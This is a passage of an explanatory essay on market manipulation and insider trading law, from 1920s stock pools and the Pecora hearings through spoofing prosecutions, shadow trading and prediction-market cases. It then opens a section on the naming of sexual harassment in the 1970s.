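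### What Pecora could compel

Newspapers had reported on pools while they were operating, before the Senate investigated them. Unlike reporters, the Senate could issue subpoenas, which order people to testify or hand over documents. Anyone who ignores a subpoena may face a penalty.

The Senate Committee on Banking and Currency began its inquiry in 1932 by examining short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. According to the Levin Center's *Ferdinand Pecora and the 1929 Stock Market Crash*, the committee failed to get important bank records, and its hearings attracted little attention. Pecora, a former prosecutor, joined the staff in January 1933 to write the final report. He thought the investigation was far too narrow and asked the senators to reopen it.

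Pecora took subpoenas to the banks himself rather than requesting documents and waiting for them. His staff stayed while employees collected the papers, then worked through the night copying them. He scheduled a hearing only once he had something damaging to ask about. The witnesses included J.P. Morgan Jr., the president of the Stock Exchange and the heads of several large banks. The hearings dominated the news.

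The most useful documents on pools were the pool agreements. A reporter could print a rumor that a pool was active in some stock, but the agreement showed when the pool started and sometimes who belonged to it. The committee listed 107 stocks in which pools had operated in 1929 and concluded that the pools were attempts to manipulate prices. But it never collected full records of what the managers bought and sold. Some agreements in its files have the signatures blacked out, and others include only the first of several signature pages. The members who testified usually said that they had traded on good information or had made it easier for others to trade, and the committee had little evidence to contradict them.

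### The 1934 Act

The *Securities Exchange Act of 1934* became law on June 6, 1934. In the Act's opening findings, Congress partly blamed manipulation and sudden swings in security prices for national emergencies and mass unemployment.

Section 9 bans wash sales and matched orders when their purpose is to create a misleading appearance of active trading. It also bans false statements by people trading the stock, and tips that the price will move because someone is trading to move it. It covers pools, without naming them, in a clause that makes it unlawful to carry out, "alone or with one or more other persons", a series of transactions that creates active trading or moves the price, if the purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. Anyone who traded at a price affected by a willful violation may sue for damages.

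Fox and his co-authors point out that the clause on pools depends almost entirely on purpose, because every purchase creates actual trading and many move the price. Even a deliberate effort to move a price can be legal, since Section 9 allows traders to peg or stabilize a price if they follow the rules of the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Section 10(b) gave the SEC power to make rules against other "manipulative or deceptive" devices, and the SEC later used it to write Rule 10b-5, the main basis for insider trading cases.

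The Act left daily policing to the exchanges, under the SEC's supervision. The New York Stock Exchange, which had refused to outlaw pools, therefore had to enforce the law against them.

### Did the pools work?

Mahoney (1999), in *The stock pools and the Securities Exchange Act*, found that the Senate's own evidence did not support the accepted story that pools pushed shares to artificial prices and sold them to a gullible public, which then suffered in the crash. Stocks with pools rose modestly around the time the pool formed. On average, they did not fall back over the following six months, although they should have if the pools had inflated their prices.

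Jiang, Mahoney and Mei (2004), in *Market Manipulation*, went further, collecting data by hand on every stock on the Exchange from 1927 to 1929 from the daily tables in the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times*. They took the Senate's list of 107 stocks and searched the investigators' papers in the National Archives for the date of each pool agreement. This left 55 stocks, as they could find no agreement for most of the others.

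The study compares each stock with others in the same industry. The abnormal return is the stock's return minus the group's average return, and abnormal turnover is the share of the company's stock that changes hands minus the group's average. The study assumes that each pool traded from five days before the agreement to 24 days after it. Eight of the pools formed within a month of a rights offering, in which a company sells new shares to its existing shareholders. Those pools seem to have mostly helped sell the new shares, so the table also gives results without them.

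| Average for each group | All pools | Without rights offerings | Ten most active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal turnover, 30 trading days | 11.7% | 17.6% | 72.5% |
| Abnormal return, 30 trading days | 3.8% | 3.7% | 11.1% |
| Total return, September 1929 to December 1939 | −40.8% | −38.4% | −62.9% |
| Total return of same-industry stocks, same period | −23.7% | −38.3% | −57.3% |

Trading did increase, and prices rose most where it increased most. That fits manipulation, but it also fits well-informed traders buying before good news. Long-run returns were supposed to distinguish the two explanations, because an inflated stock should eventually do worse than its competitors. Without the rights offerings, the pool stocks did almost exactly as badly as the rest of their industries. Neither a pool's effect on the price nor its trading volume helped predict the stock's returns over the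 decade.

The stocks were also poor targets for manipulation. Manipulators prefer small companies whose shares seldom trade, because a modest purchase moves the price. Companies with pools were about as large as others in their industries, and before the pool their shares went untraded on only 6 percent of days, compared with 19 percent for the others. Jiang and his co-authors found only one strong candidate for successful manipulation, the carmaker Studebaker, and even its shares kept pace with the industry until the company got into financial trouble in 1933.

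They suspect that many pools were trading on inside information. At least 12 of the 55 included an officer or director of the company whose stock the pool traded. One pool, which had several insiders among its members, traded Radio Corporation of America stock shortly before the company revealed that it was negotiating a merger. If they are right, the Senate found real misconduct but misdescribed it.

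The ten-year comparison is weak evidence because returns on individual pool stocks ranged from a total loss to a gain of 400 percent. With that much variation among fewer than fifty stocks, the average could easily be off by 20 percentage points, which is too imprecise to detect the reversal of a 4 percent rise. The lack of a fall in the first weeks and months is better evidence. Averages may also hide a few successful manipulations, since abnormal returns during the pools ranged from −24 to +42 percent. The sample omits nearly half of the Senate's list.

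Defenders of the 1934 rules can fairly reply that Section 9 prohibits trading for a certain purpose, whether or not it succeeds, and that a study of prices is weak evidence of what pool managers were trying to do. Jiang and his co-authors also conclude too quickly that the public was unharmed. If insiders bought shares before good news, the people who sold to them gave up the gain. Supporters can also point to a study, cited by Fox and his co-authors, of 142 SEC manipulation cases from 1990 to 2001. Most involved small, seldom-traded stocks, and prices rose during the scheme and fell afterward.

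Thel (1990), in *The Original Conception of Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act*, defends the Act on different grounds. He argues from the drafters' papers and the public debate that Congress wanted the SEC to be able to regulate nearly any practice that encouraged speculation or moved prices away from investment value. Much of the Act deals with credit and the running of exchanges. On this reading, the case for the Act never depended on whether pools had cheated anyone. That helps to justify the statute, but there is still no good evidence that pools typically fooled the public into overpaying.

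The history fits the claims-making account better than the one based on what victims could perceive. Investors already knew about pools before 1929, and some bought shares because they hoped to profit from one. The new factors were a crash that had discredited the Exchange and a determined official who had gained the power to question its members.

### Can anyone define it?

Fox and his co-authors describe the best-known attack on the concept of manipulation, which Daniel Fischel and David Ross published in 1991. They argued that manipulation has no satisfactory definition and that the law should abandon the term. An investor who thinks a stock is cheap buys it, the price goes up, and he sells. A manipulator does the same things in the same order. Only his intention differs, and courts have to guess at that. Fischel and Ross argued that a ban would therefore deter honest traders who worry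 that a prosecutor will misread their intentions.

They added that manipulation by trading alone is hardly worth banning because it loses money. In a large market, they said, a purchase should barely move the price. If the price does rise because others suspect that the buyer knows something, his later sale should push it back down by the same amount. He also buys at the higher of the two quoted prices and sells at the lower, so on average he loses the difference.

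This argument assumes that buying and selling move the price equally. Fox and his co-authors reply that the effects can differ, and that a trader can sometimes predict when they will. Their clearest example involves a bond that the holder can exchange for shares at that day's share price. Suppose a trader holds $250,000 of these bonds and the stock trades at $10. He sells 50,000 borrowed shares, driving the price down to $5 and collecting about $7.50 a share, or $375,000. At $5, his bonds convert into 50,000 shares, which he uses to repay the loan. He is $125,000 ahead, and because he never had to buy shares in the market, he didn't push the price back up. A study of 467 such bonds found that the issuers' shares lost an average of 34 percent in the following year, although those companies may have been in trouble anyway.

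A trader can also profit from a side deal. In the 1980s Ivan Boesky and a fellow shareholder held about 6.7 million shares of Gulf & Western, which had agreed to buy them at the market price. The next morning a firm run by John Mulheren bought 75,000 shares, and the price rose from $44.75 to $45. Within ten minutes the two shareholders accepted the company's offer. The extra 25 cents a share brought them nearly $1.7 million, while Mulheren lost about $64,000 on his purchase. A jury found that he had bought the shares as a favor to Boesky, but an appeals court overturned his conviction in 1991.

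These examples contradict the claim that manipulation cannot be profitable. The overturned verdict, though, supports Fischel and Ross's argument that intent is hard to prove. Fox and his co-authors partly agree. They would require direct evidence of purpose, such as an email, before penalizing a trader who merely bought and then sold. But they think some schemes require unusual conduct that a court can observe. A trader with a side deal has to buy just before the price that determines his payment is set. Another may send small losing orders to test how easily the price will move, then follow with large ones. A study of futures trading found eight high-speed firms whose orders fit that pattern.

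As of 2018, American federal appeals courts still disagreed on whether trading can be illegal manipulation when the trader has told no lies. The SEC brought manipulation cases despite this disagreement. Fox and his co-authors counted 229 such actions over five years, almost as many as the 237 for insider trading.

### Spoofing in court

Congress banned spoofing in futures markets in July 2010, as part of the Dodd-Frank Act. The provision covers spoofing, conduct of the same character, and whatever is "commonly known to the trade" by that name. It defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". This definition is close to a pure test of intent, the kind that Fischel and Ross thought unworkable. The provision also takes the name of the offense from traders' own vocabulary.

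Michael Coscia was the first trader convicted under the provision, according to Cleary Gottlieb (2017), a law firm. The Seventh Circuit's appeal opinion, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), describes about ten weeks of trading that began in August 2011. In one round, his software offered five copper contracts for sale at 32755, above the market. It then placed large orders to buy at 32740, 32745 and 32750, and the five contracts sold. Next it bid for five contracts at 32750 and placed orders to sell 184 at higher prices. As soon as the small order went through, the software cancelled the large ones. The round took about two-thirds of a second, and he gained one tick, the smallest price step the exchange allows. He repeated the process tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

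No victim could have learned much from a single trade. One large firm, for example, lost $480 in 400 milliseconds. The exchanges' records were more revealing, because they covered many orders. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 36 percent of Coscia's small orders were filled, compared with 0.08 percent of his large ones. A compliance director at another exchange testified that traders normally use one size of order with one cancellation rate, and that nobody else he had examined in that period used two sizes with two different rates.

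Coscia's lawyers argued that his orders were real, since anyone quick enough could have accepted them. They also argued that the law was unconstitutionally vague because Congress, by putting "spoofing" in quotation marks and referring to the trade, had assumed that the word had an established meaning when it did not. High-speed traders cancel 98 percent of their orders, so a prosecutor could accuse almost any of them.

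A jury convicted Coscia in 2015, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction in August 2017. It held that the words in parentheses in the statute define spoofing, so what traders meant by the term was irrelevant. It also distinguished spoofing from ordinary orders that a trader will cancel only if certain conditions arise. A trader who places such an order is willing to have it filled under some conditions, whereas Coscia never wanted his large orders filled.

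The evidence of Coscia's intent was unusually good because his plan was written into software he had commissioned. The programmer testified that Coscia wanted it to act "like a decoy", and it cancelled the large orders after a set time, if anyone began to accept them, or once the small order had gone through. A high cancellation rate alone would have proved little, since other high-speed traders had one too. A person who spoofs by hand leaves less evidence, and it remains hard to judge a trader who expects to cancel a large order but would be fairly content to have it accepted.

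Some economists are trying to identify spoofing without relying on confessions or code. In *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023) built a definition of spoofing from order-book data that identify each trader. They note that spoofing is hard to detect because it is hidden among an enormous number of orders.

The most famous spoofing case concerns the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when American share prices fell by more than 9 percent and recovered soon afterward. In April 2015, nearly five years later, the Justice Department charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in Britain, alleging that his spoofing had contributed significantly to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, but his plea does not settle how much of the fall he caused. The ban on spoofing became law two months after the crash, so it could not have applied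 to his trading that day.

### Dating pools and spoofing

| | Pools | Spoofing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First known trace | By 1921 | Before 2010 |
| Name for a wrong | Between 1929 and 1933 | By 2010 |
| Rule | June 1934 | July 2010 |
| First enforcement | By 1937 | 2013 |

In a 1921 book on Wall Street, Sereno Pratt described pools as groups that looked for undervalued stocks and bought them quietly. "Pool" was then a neutral trade term. It had become the name of a wrong by the time President Hoover asked the New York Stock Exchange to outlaw pools, sometime between the 1929 crash and the end of his presidency in March 1933. In 1937 the SEC expelled Michael Meehan, who had managed the Radio pool, from the exchanges for manipulating the shares of an aircraft company. There may have been an earlier case of this kind.

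The start of spoofing is harder to date. *The Law Surrounding Spoofing in the Derivatives and Securities Markets* (Canellos, Rangwala and colleagues, 2016) discusses efforts to stop it in futures markets before the Dodd-Frank Act, so both the conduct and the objection to it are older than the statute. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, imposed the first penalty under the new rule in 2013, when it fined Coscia and his firm. In each case, enforcement came about three years after the ban, but the pools had operated openly for at least thirteen years before Congress prohibited them.

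## Insider trading

Some 1920s stock pools probably made their money by trading on company news they heard early, and had little need to rig prices. Lawyers now call this insider trading. In American law, it means buying or selling a security on the basis of material information that the public does not have, in breach of a duty of trust, or passing on such information so that someone else can trade. Information is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. Executives often trade their own companies' shares, which is legal if they do not use such information.

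No federal statute defines insider trading. According to the SEC Historical Society's account, curated by Hohenstein (2006), enforcement grew up "despite the absence of a specific legal definition". The SEC and the courts built the definition case by case, sometimes widening it and sometimes narrowing it. Throughout, they disagreed about why the conduct is wrong. Under the equal-access theory, the trader exploits information that other investors have no way to get. Under the breach-of-duty theory, the trader betrays the person on the other side of the trade. Under the misappropriation theory, the trader betrays whoever entrusted him with the information.

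| Year | Source | Whom it reached | Theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1933 | *Goodwin v. Agassiz* | Nobody trading on an exchange | Directors owe their duty to the company |
| 1934 | Section 16(b) | Directors, officers and holders of over 10 percent, for trades within six months | None needed: they return the profit automatically |
| 1961 | *Cady, Roberts* | Insiders on an exchange, and a broker whom one of them tipped | Access and unfairness |
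| 1968 | *Texas Gulf Sulphur* | Anyone with material inside information | Equal access |
| 1980 | *Chiarella* | Only people with a duty to the other trader | Breach of duty |
| 1983 | *Dirks* | People who receive tips, if the insider gave the tip for personal benefit | Breach of duty, passed on with the tip |
| 1997 | *O'Hagan* | Outsiders who trade on information entrusted to them | Misappropriation |

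### From a copper mine to a dividend cut

In 1926 two directors of the Cliff Mining Company bought its shares on the Boston Stock Exchange. They knew of a geologist's theory that there might be copper under the company's land. A shareholder named Goodwin, who had read that the company had stopped exploring, sold his shares and later sued. The highest court of Massachusetts ruled against him in 1933. *A Birthday Toast to Texas Gulf Sulphur* (Warren, 2018) quotes the court's reasoning. The judges conceded that "law in its sanctions is not coextensive with morality", but they reasoned that trades on an exchange are impersonal, and that an honest director could hardly find the seller and tell him everything before each purchase. They would have looked more closely at a director who personally sought out a shareholder to buy his stock.

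Congress took a cruder approach a year later in the Securities Exchange Act. Section 16(b) makes directors, officers and large shareholders hand over to the company any profit from buying and selling its shares within six months. Nobody has to prove that they had inside information. An officer who buys at $20 in January and sells at $30 in May owes the company $10 a share, even if he sold to pay for a new roof. If he waits until August, he owes nothing under this section, whatever he knew. The section also doesn't cover trades by friends he tips off.

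The SEC adopted Rule 10b-5 in 1942, after its Boston office reported that a company president was buying out his own shareholders. He told them business was bad when he knew earnings were about to quadruple. The rule forbids fraud in connection with the purchase or sale of any security but does not mention inside information. For almost twenty years, regulators and courts used it against insiders mainly in face-to-face dealings with shareholders, like the president's.

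A dividend cut at Curtiss-Wright, an aircraft manufacturer, changed how insider trading was treated. The board voted for the cut and authorized a telegram to notify the New York Stock Exchange. Western Union received the telegram at 11:12 a.m., the news appeared on the Dow Jones ticker at 11:48, and the telegram reached the exchange at 12:29 p.m. One of the directors, J. Cheever Cowdin, also worked for the brokerage Cady, Roberts. Apparently assuming that the news was out, he told a colleague there, Robert Gintel, who placed orders to sell Curtiss-Wright shares. Gintel settled with the SEC and accepted a twenty-day suspension.

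William Cary, a law professor who had become chairman of the SEC in 1961, used this modest case to write a general rule that a person with inside information must either disclose it or abstain from trading. He based the duty on a relationship that gives access to information meant only for a corporate purpose, and on the unfairness of using that information against people who cannot get it. According to Warren, no common-law court had ever found such a duty in anonymous trading on an exchange. Warren objects that Gintel could not have known he was breaking the law, and that the settlement kept the new rule from judges who might have rejected it. Both complaints seem fair. Warren also speculates that Cary may have suggested the settlement for that reason.

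### Texas Gulf Sulphur and equal access

The rule reached a federal appeals court in a case about insiders at the Texas Gulf Sulphur Company. In 1963 the company drilled near Timmins, Ontario, and confirmed a large deposit of copper and zinc. It ordered its exploration group to keep quiet while it bought rights to the surrounding land, and it denied the discovery several times before announcing it on April 16, 1964. In the meantime, some of its officers and employees bought shares and call options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, and others tipped off friends. Before the first hole was drilled, these insiders and the people they tipped held 1,135 shares and no call options. By the end of March they held 8,235 shares and options on 12,300 more. The share price, which had been just under $18, reached a high of $58 after the public learned of the ore.

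The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, decided the SEC's suit in 1968. It treated the purchases as evidence that the drilling results were material, since some of the buyers had never owned the company's stock or options before. It then applied Cary's rule to "anyone in possession of material inside information", reasoning that investors on an exchange should have relatively equal access to such information. The court also held one director liable for an order he placed after the press conference ended, because the news had not yet appeared on the ticker.

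Hohenstein reports that the decision puzzled some people, because the company had lawfully hidden the ore from the landowners whose mineral rights it bought, yet its officers could not hide it from people selling shares. Treating unequal access to information as the wrong does not explain this difference well. Treating breach of duty as the wrong explains it better, because the officers worked for the shareholders, not the landowners.

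The court's reasoning has a further weakness, which Bainbridge (2017), in *Equal Access to Information*, calls a fraud. The judges supported equal access by citing two cases decided before Rule 10b-5 existed, neither of which uses the words "equal" or "access". They also cited two law review items, a transcript of panel remarks by Cary and an article by Arthur Fleischer, whom Cary later identified as the ghostwriter of *Cady, Roberts*. The apparently independent support for the theory therefore came largely from the two men who had written the decision it was based on.

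Bainbridge says he is judging only whether the court was honest about its sources, not whether it reached the right result. His charge holds up for equal access as a general principle. It would go too far if it meant that Congress had shown no interest in insider trading, because the stated purpose of Section 16(b) is to prevent the "unfair use of information" by insiders.

### A printer, an analyst and a lawyer

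After 1968 the SEC tried to extend the rule to outsiders, and to news that came from outside the company whose shares they traded. Vincent Chiarella handled documents at a financial printer in New York. Companies planning takeovers disguised the names of their targets in the drafts, but he worked them out from other details, bought the targets' shares and made about $30,000. A jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1980 because silence is fraud only when someone has a duty to speak, and Chiarella had no relationship of trust with the sellers.

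Courts had already made exceptions to the equal-access rule. A company planning a takeover usually buys some of the target's shares before it announces its bid, from sellers who know less than it does. The Second Circuit allowed this because the bidder creates the information rather than receiving it from someone else.

The case of Raymond Dirks, an analyst who specialized in insurance companies, shows the harm a broader rule could have done. In 1973 a former officer of Equity Funding told him that the company had invented much of its business. Dirks investigated, found employees who confirmed the story, and urged the *Wall Street Journal* to publish it, but the paper declined. He also told clients, who sold more than $16 million of the stock before the fraud became public. The SEC censured him. The Supreme Court reversed the censure in 1983, holding that a person who receives a tip inherits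 a duty only if the insider breached one by giving the tip for personal benefit, and the recipient knows or should know it. The officer had breached no duty, because he had wanted to expose a fraud. Justice Lewis Powell, who wrote both this opinion and *Chiarella*, feared that a broad rule would discourage analysts from questioning company officers. Such a rule would also have penalized analysts for passing on what insiders disclose, which is one of the few ways that information reaches people who can act on it.

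These decisions did not cover outsiders who trade on stolen information. James O'Hagan was a partner in a Minneapolis law firm whose client, Grand Metropolitan, was planning to bid for Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury stock and options and made more than $4.3 million. He owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, so under *Chiarella* he had not defrauded them. In 1997 the Supreme Court held that he had defrauded his firm and its client by pretending to be loyal while secretly using their information.

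The Court accepted that, under the misappropriation theory, O'Hagan would not have violated Rule 10b-5 if he had told the firm and the client that he was going to trade. He would have deceived neither of them, although the sellers would have been just as ignorant. American law thus protects the owner of a secret directly and other investors mostly as a side effect. The European Union's rule is closer to requiring equal access to information. It generally forbids anyone who has inside information from trading if they know, or ought to know, that it is inside information.

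### Was it accepted before the SEC objected?

In *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966), the legal scholar Henry Manne wrote that insider trading had been common in business and that everybody had accepted it until the SEC's campaign of the early 1960s changed people's minds. Legal academics largely believed this account for the next fifty years. If Manne was right, moral judgment followed the law, and a determined regulator can make people see an ordinary practice as wrong.

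More recent historical research supports only part of his account. People at the beginning of the twentieth century thought insider trading went on everywhere, but they disagreed openly about whether it was proper. The argument grew along with large public companies, whose shareholders had never met the directors. Some of the disputes sound modern, such as those over who owned the information and whether outsiders would keep buying shares in a market that favored insiders. Other critics saw insider trading as a kind of manipulation, an objection few economists would make now.

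Legal sources from the period also show disapproval. In 1909 the Supreme Court ruled against a director who had bought a shareholder's stock through an agent, hiding his identity and his knowledge that the government was about to buy the company's land. A year later H. L. Wilgus argued in the *Michigan Law Review* that directors who buy stock from their shareholders should have to disclose what they know. Even the judges in *Goodwin* spoke of practices that "do violence to prevailing standards of upright business men". On this evidence, the law followed a moral argument that was already several decades old.

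The early debates refute Manne's claim that insider trading was universally accepted, but they don't show whether most investors condemned it in 1960, and the SEC's cases may well have persuaded people who had been undecided. Hohenstein's history opens with a letter that Warren S. Loud sent the SEC in March 1964, a month before Texas Gulf announced its find. Loud complained about "riggers" and specialists who had most of the inside facts. One letter is little evidence of public opinion, but it shows that at least one investor still didn't distinguish manipulation from the use of inside information.

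In 1961, Cary added a duty that the SEC could enforce in trades on an exchange. Sellers had learned nothing new about what was happening to them. A seller on an exchange does not know who bought his shares or what the buyer knew, so complaints from victims were never likely to lead to a rule.

### Manne's economic defense

Manne also thought insider trading was useful. Suppose a company's shares trade at $10 and the announcement of a discovery will raise them to $16. If insiders may buy before the announcement, the price might climb to $13 by then. The price becomes more accurate sooner, and an investor who was going to sell that week anyway gets up to $3 more. Manne added that trading profits are a good way to pay the people who make discoveries, because a salary fixed in advance cannot reflect an innovation that nobody foresaw.

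There is some evidence that insiders' trades bring information into share prices. In a 1992 study, Lisa Meulbroek examined illegal trades from SEC cases and found that prices moved by an abnormal 3 percent on average on days when insiders traded. Almost half of the rise in share prices before takeover announcements came on those days. A press release would still inform the market faster and more completely.

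The argument about pay is weaker. Insiders can profit from bad news as easily as from good by selling short, so allowing insider trading would also reward an executive for a failed product. It would reward anyone who heard the news, including a printer or lawyer who had contributed nothing, and give officers a reason to delay announcements until they had finished buying. Their buying could also reveal information the company may need to keep secret. Texas Gulf was still buying land while its officers were buying shares, and a rising share price could have alerted the landowners.

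A more sympathetic critic could reply that companies should decide for themselves whether to allow insider trading. If inside information is the company's property, the company could let its officers trade on it as part of their pay, just as it can let them use a company car. This argument fits *O'Hagan* rather well, but it leaves out the cost to other investors, since traders who quote prices would widen their quotes against insiders just as they do against spoofers.

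Present-day data are poor for measuring whether outsiders lose from insider trading, because insiders who break the law try to hide. Mathijs Cosemans and Rik Frehen avoided this problem by studying share trades from the eighteenth century, when no law restricted insiders. They measured insiders' gains and outsiders' losses in the same market. Their results are better evidence than a list of people the SEC happened to catch, and they make it hard to call insider trading a victimless crime. But they can't settle Manne's larger argument, because he could accept a transfer from outsiders to insiders in return for better information or better management. Eighteenth-century markets also had few companies and slow news, so they are an uncertain guide to modern exchanges.

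### Laws without prosecutions

By the end of the 1990s, most countries with a stock exchange had followed the United States in banning insider trading. Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk surveyed all 103 countries that had stock exchanges for *The World Price of Insider Trading* (2002). They found that 87 had insider trading laws, but only 38 had ever enforced them by prosecuting someone. Before 1990, 34 had such laws and 9 had enforced them.

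Bhattacharya and Daouk then tested whether insider trading laws and their enforcement affected the cost of equity, which is the return that investors demand for holding a company's shares. Investors who expect to lose money to insiders should pay less for shares, which makes it more expensive for companies to raise money. After controlling for several other influences, Bhattacharya and Daouk found that the cost of equity did not change when a country passed a law but fell significantly after the first prosecution.

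*When No Law Is Better Than a Good Law*, a 2009 paper using the same data, found that in some countries the cost of equity rose after the government passed an insider trading law and failed to enforce it. Honest insiders may have obeyed the law and stopped trading, leaving the others with less competition and more to gain from each secret.

These comparisons are suggestive, but they do not show that prosecutions caused the fall. A country that has just built a regulator capable of bringing a first prosecution may also be improving its courts and accounting rules or opening its market to foreign investors, and any of these could make shares more attractive. Statistical controls remove only the influences that researchers have measured. The result also concerns only the first prosecution, so a regulator cannot use it to decide how many more to bring. Still, it is a reason not to measure how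 seriously countries treat a wrong by counting their statutes.

### Trading in another company's shares

In August 2016, Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the cancer-drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy his employer. Within minutes he bought call options in Incyte, a cancer-drug company of similar size that had no part in the deal. He bought no Medivation stock. Investors took the purchase as a sign that similar companies might also be bought, so Incyte's shares rose about 8 percent, and Panuwat made roughly $107,000.

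The three theories lead to different results in this case. The equal access theory would cover Panuwat's trade, since other investors could not have known about Pfizer's plans. The theory based on breach of duty to the other trader would not cover it, because he owed nothing to Incyte's shareholders. The misappropriation theory covers it only if he betrayed Medivation, which depends on what he had promised. Medivation's policy barred employees from using its confidential information to trade in the securities of other public companies, and the SEC relied heavily on that wording.

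A jury found Panuwat liable in April 2024, and the judge imposed a penalty of about $321,000. In June 2026 he asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Ex-Pharma Exec Fights SEC 'Shadow Trading' Win At 9th Circ*. He argues that the company's policies permitted the trades, and that upholding the verdict would encourage companies to write vague policies. An awkward result of the shadow trading theory is that two executives could make the same trade on the same news, and only the one whose employer had written a broader policy would be liable.

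The usual name for this conduct, "shadow trading", comes from academic research published in 2021, the year the SEC sued Panuwat and five years after his trade. In that research, Mihir Mehta, David Reeb and Wanli Zhao found signs of informed trading in the shares of a company's competitors and business partners before the company made important announcements.

### Bets on a raid

Prediction markets sell contracts that pay out if a given event happens, such as an election result or a military operation. These contracts involve no company or shareholders, so much of the insider trading law built up since 1961 does not fit them. The nearest federal law is commodities law, which has never required equal access to information. A grain company, for example, may trade wheat futures on what it knows about its own business. But a 2011 Commodity Futures Trading Commission rule, modeled on Rule 10b-5,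 covers misappropriated information, and Congress has separately barred federal employees from using nonpublic government information in such trades.

Prosecutors are testing this law on Gannon Van Dyke, a Special Forces master sergeant who helped plan the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. They say he opened an account on the prediction market Polymarket eight days before the raid, spent $33,934 on contracts about Maduro's removal and American operations in Venezuela, and won more than $400,000. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty to five charges, and jury selection began in Manhattan on December 7, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026). His lawyers have suggested he could have relied on public information.

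They also deny that commodities law covers the contracts. *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (Fisher, 2026) describes an October hearing at which one of them argued that this was "gambling, not hedging". She said that a swap, the kind of contract the law covers, must have a direct connection to some economic outcome. Judge Margaret Garnett asked her to consider Venezuela's oil wealth. Garnett also said that the core of the alleged crime was an official's use of classified information, and that "the swap is just part of it". She has left the question of whether the contracts are swaps for the trial, and Inquisitr reports that it could decide three of the five charges.

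Appeals courts disagree on how to classify these markets. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit let Nevada's gambling regulators pursue the sports contracts of Kalshi, another prediction market, in a ruling that Law360's *9th Circ. Rules Against Kalshi In Sports Wager Circuit Split* describes as creating a conflict between circuits. Van Dyke's prosecutors say that contracts on the capture of a president are different because they are "inherently economic", as Tupikova (2026) reported in *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*. A narrow definition of a swap could leave some insider bets outside federal commodities law, even when the conduct is the same as in bets the law covers.

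Another defense lawyer asked to whom Van Dyke could pay restitution, since nobody could identify the people who had lost to him. The Massachusetts judges relied on much the same argument about anonymous exchanges in 1933. The argument should count for less under the misappropriation theory, because the victim is the government, which owned the secret. A soldier who bets on a secret raid may also reveal it to anyone watching the prices, which is a more serious harm than other bettors' losses.

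The case went from bet to indictment in about four months. Investigators already had a name for the conduct, and Polymarket had flagged the trades to the authorities. Other prosecutions are under way. Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* discusses the case against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google employee, which may help settle how far American commodities law applies to trading abroad. Polymarket has referred dozens of its traders to the Justice Department (Tupikova, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, 2026). The quick indictment shows how fast recognition can be once someone notices a trade, but it shows little about how often that happens, because nobody knows how many insiders the platforms have missed.

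### Dating the prohibition

Evidence of insider trading goes back at least to the eighteenth-century trades that Cosemans and Frehen studied. People were treating it as a distinct wrong by about 1910, when Wilgus published his article, although the phrase "insider trading" became standard later. Section 16(b) covered some trades by some insiders in 1934, but American exchanges had no general prohibition until Cary wrote one in November 1961. That rule came more than a century and a half after the first known trades and about fifty years after Wilgus's article.

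The SEC announced the general rule and first enforced it in the same decision, the one that suspended Gintel. With pools and spoofing, traders had about three years between the ban and the first known penalty. Gintel had no warning, which is the main drawback of letting an enforcement agency define a wrong case by case.

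## Sexual harassment and the claim that victims lacked the concept

Sexual harassment is, roughly, unwanted sexual conduct toward someone at work or in education. American law recognizes two forms. In the first, a supervisor makes a job or promotion depend on sex. In the second, supervisors or coworkers make the workplace intimidating or offensive. Unlike a person who sells shares to an insider, who never learns who cheated him, a harassed employee usually knows who did it and what he did. Even so, the conduct had no settled name until the 1970s. The philosopher Miranda Fricker attributes this to a missing concept, and her main example is a case at Cornell University. Other philosophers have disputed almost every step of her argument.

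### Carmita Wood's claim

Carmita Wood started work in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell in 1966. Five years later she became its first female administrative assistant, which brought her into regular contact with a professor. By later accounts, he brushed against her breasts while reaching for papers and once cornered her in an elevator and kissed her. According to *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy 2023), the stress gave her chronic arm pain that several doctors could not relieve. She asked for a transfer, failed to get one, and resigned in 1974. She then applied for unemployment benefits, but New York required people who had quit their jobs to have had a good reason.

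Accounts differ on what Wood told the state. Susan Brownmiller's 1999 memoir, on which Fricker relies, says that Wood was "at a loss to describe the hateful episodes" and told the claims investigator only that her reasons were personal. Her supporters' press release, *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation* (Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné, 1975), says that the unemployment service ruled her reasons "personal" and "non-compelling". Both accounts could be true if an official repeated her word. But if "personal" was only the official's word, Wood may have explained herself well enough and been refused anyway.

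In the fall of 1974, Lin Farley, a former Associated Press reporter, was teaching a course on women and work at Cornell. She had found little to read on the subject, so she asked her students to talk about their own jobs. *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement* (Carrie Baker, 2005) quotes Farley as saying that everyone in the group had quit or been fired at least once because of how men behaved. Then Wood told Farley a similar story. Farley's colleague Karen Sauvigné recalled that none of them had told anyone before.

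The group planned a speak-out, a meeting at which women would testify about their experiences, and needed a term for the publicity. Erin Blakemore reports that they considered "coercion" and "intimidation" before settling on "sexual harassment". On May 4, 1975, 275 women came and about twenty testified. *Speak Out Draws Tears and Anger* (Friedman, 1975) describes a mail clerk whose boss put a permanent letter in her file calling her a poor worker after she finally reacted angrily to his advances. Another woman had given up on law school because a professor she had turned down would not recommend her. Wood never got her benefits on appeal.

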